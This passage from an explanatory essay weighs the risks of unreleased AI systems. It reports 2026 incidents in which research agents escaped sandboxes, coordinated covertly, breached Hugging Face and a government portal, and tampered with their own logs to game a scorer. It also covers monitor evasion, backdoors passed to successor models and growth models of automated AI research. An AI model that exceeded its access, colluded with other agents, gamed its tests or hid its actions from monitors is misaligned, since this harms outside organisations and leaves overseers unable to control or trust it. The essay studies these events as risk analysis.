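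Neither argument implies that release is harmless. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. It also accepts that keeping a model secret gives some protection against thieves. But secrecy also means that people can't prepare for what the model can do. METR gives the example of an image generator that can make photorealistic fakes of anything, and that its developer has trained only to do what users ask. People who know that such a model exists can treat pictures with suspicion, which makes them harder to fool.

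### Theft, insider misuse and the system's own actions

METR describes three ways in which an unreleased system could harm people outside the company. The simplest is theft, in which thieves could copy the weights, or steal the company's methods and train their own model. A company can end the risks of internal use by switching a model off, but thieves can still steal the weights for as long as they exist. Theft is a risk of unreleased systems even if a stolen model has in effect been released, because the developer didn't choose to release it and keeping it off the market wouldn't have prevented the theft.

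The second route is misuse by insiders. Employees or executives might use the system for their own ideological or practical ends, as in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. Release adds to the danger of misuse by giving many more people access. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a powerful AI system for mass murder. A company with 5,000 employees has about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, while a product with a billion users would have about a thousand of them. The comparison changes if safeguards stop nearly all customers but don't apply to staff. An insider may also have a far more capable system than anything on sale.

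Third, the system could cause harm through its own actions. METR suggests that an agent with unintended goals could sabotage further AI research, copy its weights to computers outside the company, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion. It could start during training, before anyone had tested the finished model. Stix and colleagues focus on "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. Such a system could gain access and resources while appearing to do its job.

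A system with no network connection could do this only through the people who read its output. But companies build these systems to do work, and most valuable work requires access to things like the company's code or the internet. So premise 4 depends on how well a company can contain a system it is also trying to use. The public got its first detailed evidence on this in 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

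In July 2026 an internal OpenAI research model drove a break-in at Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub. OpenAI had not intended to release the model, which was about the same scale as its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the agents on isolated virtual computers and intended them to work separately, without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and worked together through an improvised message board.

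The table combines dates from OpenAI's account with those in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
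| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails, and later rebuilds the service |
| July 8 | Agents have internet access and a message board again |
| July 11–13 | The break-in at Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

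Axios reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

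OpenAI recognised what its agents had done about nine days after the peak began, and nearly eight weeks after the first sightings in late May. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI still didn't know that it was the source. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because staff had twice seen part of the activity without understanding how serious it was.

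At OpenAI's request, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research studied the events of July 7 to 13. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and sent 70,000 messages, Forlini reports, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the agents' effort went into getting credit for tasks they hadn't properly solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but they expected the scoring program to detect this. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. These efforts were unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't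 include the check they were trying to defeat.

The breach lends some support to the old argument that an AI system will gather resources because they help with almost any goal. Some agents set aside their own tasks to collect credentials and access for the group, although the original goal was only a test score. OpenAI had started the agents separately, but most of those behind the break-in ran on one model and came to share an aim, which made them close to a single system. The group was still disorderly. Agents got in each other's way, some refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. One agent had doubts about attacking a real company, but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

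OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. It identified four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and paused some training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

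### How much the missing safeguards explain

The agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's commercial products. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and knew what to look for.

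The breach is poor evidence of what the same model would have done as a product, but much better evidence about internal deployment, because developers often switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, also took part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data into a public dataset. Conditions inside the company therefore mattered at least as much as whether OpenAI intended to release a given model.

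Safeguards that make incidents 100 times rarer may also not be enough if companies run many more agents. Suppose one run in 100 would compromise other systems without safeguards, and one in 10,000 with them. In 10,000 runs, the safeguards would cut the expected number of incidents from 100 to one. In a million runs, the expected number would be 100 even with the safeguards. These rates are invented, but companies already run agents in very large numbers.

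### Other incidents in 2026

An OpenAI research model entered a restricted Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on June 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had given an agent a research task about public spending on medicines, not a hacking test, and that it tried various techniques until it reached files that were not public. Investigators have found no evidence that it obtained personal information. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on September 10 by emailing a general mailbox. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

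Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's first search missed one case from January 2026, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, though believing they were in a simulation would give them some excuse.

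Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given it internet access. Because the institute ran the tests, this wasn't strictly internal deployment, but it happened in about one in five runs, so such behaviour need not be a rare accident. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

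These cases make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face breach as one company's bad luck. Whether they count as failures of security or alignment, an unreleased model reached outsiders' computers, and the developers often took weeks or months to find out.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had already assessed this danger a few months earlier. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, it studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) asks whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded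 that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months.

The agents were good at software work when the results were easy to check, and could finish some projects that would take experts weeks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. They could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

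The evidence about motive was mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, since the agents went to extraordinary lengths for a test score and showed little sign of pursuing any other goal.

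To see whether harmful actions could succeed, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A monitor can read the similar planning of the leading models, because they still did their hard reasoning in written language. This protection would weaken if models learned to plan without writing their reasoning down, or to write misleading versions of it.

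The events of July largely supported METR's view. The agents' activity went unrecognised for weeks and survived one attempt at repair, after which they had a message board again by July 8. But the people who led that repair closed some security holes without knowing about the message board or realising how much the agents' communication mattered. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it began stopping the test runs, and its account mentions no attempt by the agents to prevent this. The agents could restore their message board after a routine repair, but they might still have been unable to resist a company determined to shut them down.

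The assessment had serious limits, most of which METR states openly. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and the public might never have learned that it had taken part. Companies could also have private information removed or anonymised, and METR mentioned removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to the assessment. Still, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which made METR more independent than in its earlier work with developers.

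### How low the risk was in July

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. It argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. For the kinds of misalignment it knows about and those that appear only in certain situations, it argues that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of the models than from customers' use. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call its products safe, but little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own private use of models. The comparison doesn't cover deliberate misuse, for which release could still be the greater danger.

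In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, though only as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

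Their review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the company's check. In November, after much deeper access to Anthropic's data, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It covers AI systems that do AI research, and also found that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low.

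If the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, the conclusion holds only for models of about that ability and may not hold for those built since July. Good safeguards could keep the risk low as capabilities grow, but the summer's incidents showed that companies did not always have them in place during tests.

None of the known incidents came close to a catastrophe. Agents took code, credentials and some data, but there is no report that anyone died or that a company permanently lost control of a model. Forlini raises a similar attack on a bank or a hospital as a worse possibility, but even that would normally fall far short of mass death. To cause a catastrophe, an internal system would have to withstand a determined effort to stop it or do something irreversible before anyone noticed. METR's findings suggest that the agents of early 2026 could not have withstood such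 an effort. The risk of an irreversible act depends partly on how quickly a company notices. Nine days would be plenty of time for a system capable of it, though no one has shown that any current system is.

The incidents therefore give limited support to the first half of premise 4. Keeping a system in-house doesn't reliably contain harm, so it wouldn't reliably prevent a catastrophe if the system were capable of causing one. Premise 3 covers whether any system will be that capable.

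All of these incidents involved models from leading developers, which fits the concentration claim. But those companies test their models for hacking ability and can search millions of records for misbehaviour. A smaller firm that runs an open-weight model may have nobody checking for it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If they do, the same kind of break-in could begin in places where it is even less likely to be noticed.

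## What happens when AI systems do AI research

The breaches of 2026 showed that unreleased models can harm outsiders directly. Premise 4 also covers a model that never interacts with anything outside the company because it only does AI research. The danger is that such a model might build a successor far stronger than itself, or pass its flaws on to a successor that people trust more. It could do either without knowing anything about pathogens or power grids.

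### From one model to a stronger one

The process starts with ordinary engineering.

1. A company asks its best model to find ways of training AI with less computing power.
2. Some of the ideas work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.
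3. The company uses the savings to train a better model, or to run more copies of the one it has.
4. The better model, or the larger group of copies, looks for the next set of ideas.

A saving of 1% changes little. Each round of research could be slower or faster than the one before, because the easy ideas run out while the researchers get better.

A standard model from the economics of innovation weighs these two effects against each other. Let *S* be the level of a company's software, meaning how much AI work it can get from a fixed number of chips. Let *R* be its research effort, which has nothing to do with the risk *R* in the first section. Software then improves at the rate

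d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) · *R*^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, each doubling of *S* multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(−β). The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate rises by less because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

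When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI instead does all of it on a fixed number of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because better software means more research effort. The percentage growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β), and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, and slows down without ever stopping if λ is less than β. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if the first takes six months.

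| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 35 months |
| 0 | 100% | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 115% | 121 months |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that their lengths add up to a finite total. The equation implies infinitely good software after about 46 months, which is impossible, so the model must fail before then. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes an estimate of how far today's software is from its effective limits. In the last row, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but software still becomes a thousand times better in about ten years. Showing that λ is less than β would therefore rule out an explosion, but not a far stronger successor.

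*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from the empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in the terms used here means λ could exceed β. Researchers often express this condition as the ratio λ/β, the number of times software doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. Whitfill and Wu cite an earlier analysis by Erdil and colleagues that also found such returns possible, though with imperfect evidence that varied from one field to another. The evidence is too rough to show whether the first row or the last applies, because only a small difference between λ and β separates them.

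The model also treats all software improvements alike. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more research, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, gains in efficiency would add less and less. For example, ten times as many AI programmers are of little use to a company whose staff can't decide what to program. Progress would then depend on AI learning to do the remaining human tasks.

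### Computing power and other slow steps

Sceptics object that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Nobody knows whether a new training method works until somebody has trained a model with it. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but enough chips for only ten large experiments a month, most of them would have little to do.

The general principle is Amdahl's law, from computer design. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI does half the work a hundred times as fast as people did, the project goes only about twice as fast. If it does 90% of the work at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes an early case, in which human review of the company's code became a bottleneck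 once Claude was writing much more of it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible shortages: human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for running the AI researchers, and computing power for training the next model. In its analysis, adding these doesn't change the form of the condition for self-sustaining progress, but each shortage can make the condition harder to meet by weakening the link from better AI to faster research. People with very different expectations agree that shortages could slow progress. Anthropic, for example, expects the acceleration to continue but names energy, chip production and research judgement as the things that might stop it.

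Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how much a shortage of chips would matter by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power. The table shows how much total research effort rises if labour increases a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. It assumes the two have equal weight at the start.

| σ | How labour relates to computing power | Rise in research effort |
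|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Labour is a good substitute | About 35-fold |
| 1 | Intermediate case | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | Each needs the other | About 2-fold |
| 0 | Extra labour is useless without more computing power | None |

If σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

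Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated σ from how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff as the price of each changed. They got 2.58 in one version of the analysis and −0.10 in the other. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first result allows a software explosion, while the second almost rules it out.

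The two results conflict because they measure different things. The first version counts raw computing power, which became far cheaper relative to wages over the period. Companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs, as expected if computing power can replace staff. The second version counts experiments close to the size of the largest models, and these became more expensive. If the price of computing power halves but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, an experiment on that scale costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments even though the price rose faster than wages, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace them.

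Neither estimate is reliable, as Whitfill and Wu largely acknowledge. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was one-third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The bottleneck might also loosen as AI improves. A summary of Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could continue to do so. This is only a partial answer, because companies tend to use such gains to train larger frontier models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective scale of the frontier model and of the experiments by the same proportion, so the number of experiments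 at frontier scale stays the same.

Getting more information from small experiments would help more. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from a test a thousandth of its size, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu's result holds only if the ratio of test size to model size stays constant. It might not, because AI systems could become better than people at extrapolating from small tests. They might also need fewer experiments if they design and choose them more carefully, a possibility Whitfill and Wu raise.

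A shortage of chips would therefore slow the loop but not necessarily stop it. It would also favour the companies that own the most chips, which supports the concentration claim. Those companies would also have an advantage if labour could easily replace experiments, because AI labour runs on chips too.

### Progress inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. AI performs best when someone has already set the goal and the way to measure success. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend on how slow the original code was, as Anthropic notes, so the comparison between models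 is more informative than the multiples themselves.

Another Anthropic project was closer to real research. Agents had to find out whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the best the strong model could do with correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

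Anthropic also tested judgement by collecting 129 moments from real work at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier had scored 51%. Anthropic had deliberately picked the researchers' mistakes, so the 64% doesn't show that the model had better judgement than they did. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of progress, but the results from these other cases are a better guide to how far the models still had to go.

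OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths and how often people have to step in, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Researchers presumably give agents the tasks they think agents can manage, so these rates may overstate what agents could do across all of the company's research.

The largest change is that AI now leads more of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's own classification of its AI research and development. By August 2026, AI led 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. AI leads a task when an agent does most of it from a general request, while people supervise the agent, correct it and approve the result. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. At OpenAI, agents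 put in 5.7 workdays for each workday by a human researcher.

These figures measure activity better than progress. An agent can work for a week on something useless, and Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect real-world automation either. It suggests that companies also track how researchers spend their time and how much research money goes on equipment rather than people.

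### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

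That conclusion rests partly on a combined index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

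METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other causes probably helped start it in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not one of them. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" there.

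Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis. Outsiders would need that analysis most to judge between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

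Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be working about ten times as fast to produce the doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on software and on the computing power used for training. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and only software has sped up, software must now be improving three times as fast to double the total.
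2. Software progress depends in turn on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, a threefold acceleration takes nine times as much labour, because 3 is the square root of 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

Cotra allows for a smaller speedup at the first step and ends with a rough estimate of tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

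Her calculation can also support the sceptics. If ten times the labour has only doubled the pace, the shortage of experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas are already absorbing most of the gain. But METR's finding is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero. If extra labour were useless without more experiments, AI researchers could not have doubled the pace unless the company had also found a way to run more or better experiments.

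METR's result bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's models as of July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. In early November, Cotra thought Anthropic had also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10 the company said it had, basing this on the progress it expected rather than on what its current models had done.

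### Two papers the agents couldn't write

The evidence on open-ended research is much less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public, and the original authors knew the questions well enough to judge the attempts.

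An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two questions for six days. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, and it had access to the open web and to processors for experiments. The authors reviewed the two papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did almost all of the engineering by themselves. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six statistics it had designed, found that none worked well, and decided to write a paper about a negative result. One of the authors called its conclusion "a huge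 leap". Both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with a different approach. A good AI reviewer could in principle help train better researchers. But both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from this experiment whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

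Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan are well-known sceptics about explosive AI progress, which they acknowledge could have influenced the study. They recruited colleagues with other views and published most of their records. A second run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, covered one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors had given a median 30% chance that the agents would reach the standard for acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. Most had also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

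The study's models are no longer the best, and METR's assessment, which covers the months up to October, suggests that progress has stayed fast. But the assessment doesn't repeat the test that the agents failed, which was to turn an open question into research that experts would accept. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat that test with newer models.

Their results and METR's are compatible. AI can double the pace of a company's progress while people still choose the problems and recognise dead ends. It can't develop its successors without people until it does those things as well, unless AI companies can make most of their progress without that kind of judgement. Anthropic thinks they largely can. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what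 breaks and fixing it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect rapid gains in things a computer can score, such as efficiency, but not explosive progress in all areas.

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where both sides expect AI to help the most, so its finding doesn't settle their disagreement. It shows that AI can speed up its own development substantially before the loop closes. That speedup makes a much stronger successor likely, and it is enough for this part of premise 4 if the successor is strong enough to meet premise 3. Nobody has shown the runaway acceleration in the first row of the growth table. Even a closed loop would leave in place the limits outside the company that the diffusion view relies on.

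### Flaws passed to successors

A research model could also do harm by corrupting its successor. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

1. A company trains a model that has a flaw, such as a readiness to fake results or a hidden goal, and its tests miss the flaw.
2. The company has the model work on its successor. The model writes some of the training data, scores the successor's answers during training and helps to build the tests.
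3. The successor picks up the flaw from the data or the scores. If the first model has hidden goals, it might also plant a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off.
4. The successor passes its tests because the flawed model helped to write them.
5. The company trusts the more capable successor with a larger part of the work on the next model.

The flaw can spread without any plotting. A model that gives high scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right, will train its successor to sound confident. Anthropic also warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. But it says that capable, well-aligned models might instead find solutions that people have missed, and that it is least certain about this part of the future.

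Some parts of the cycle already exist. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents at frontier companies generate and filter training data and supply some of the scores used in training. They also report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. But the complete cycle is still a hypothesis. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were mostly trying to finish a task or raise a score, and there was little sign that they were trying to shape later models.

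How long a flaw persists across generations of models depends on how well people check each generation. Suppose every flaw passes to the next model unless the developer catches it. If the developer catches half of all flaws in each generation, a given flaw has about a 3% chance of surviving five generations. If it catches one in ten, the chance is 59%. The catch rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out new flaws.

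Checking of AI research may get worse as AI does more of the work. Pistillo and colleagues call companies' transfer of AI research to agents the "Handoff", and they divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They consider the transfer of the work nearly complete and the transfer of review well advanced. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags, reading them all at that rate would take nearly two years, though the company could presumably bring in more people.

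Oversight may still be good when human reviewers read so few records, because the monitors may be picking the right ones. The important figure is how many real problems both the monitors and the reviewers miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring it by planting flaws, much as the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' displays. Apollo has run tests like this on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one for the human reviewers.

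Even good monitoring leaves a delay between detecting a problem and stopping it. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. People may also approve work they no longer understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* observes that none of the measures Anthropic and OpenAI publish covers how well staff understand the research. Neither company has said what level of any measure would lead it to limit automation.

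People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Companies have a reason to hand these over too, because the steps left to people limit how much automation can speed up the whole process (Amdahl's law). Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the wait, they would take about a fifth of the time. A company that gives up this speed risks falling behind its rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes that Anthropic sped up even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in capabilities. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect agents to be able to develop their successors without human involvement by 2027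 or 2028.

AI systems can pass flaws to their successors whatever the growth model. Even if λ is well below β and chips are scarce, a company can hand its research to a flawed model and trust the result. This would pose a catastrophic risk only if the successor were capable of causing a catastrophe, but it could reach that level gradually. Any copies or derivatives of the model would also have the flaw. If the developer released the weights, the flaw could persist for years in systems far behind the frontier.

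## The diffusion view: risk arises when AI is put to use

Each AI system starts out as a set of weights on a company's computers, however quickly AI systems improve their successors. The diffusion view holds that the good or harm it then does depends on how people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the main statement of this view, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they included "normal" to make clear what they were arguing against, not to suggest that AI is unimportant, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

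Proponents of the diffusion view accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so a breakthrough in mathematics or coding doesn't refute their view. Their claim is about the long chain of events between a new capability and its effects on the world. If most of the danger arises in that chain, a system that never leaves its developer should be much less dangerous than premise 4 implies.

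### From invention to everyday use

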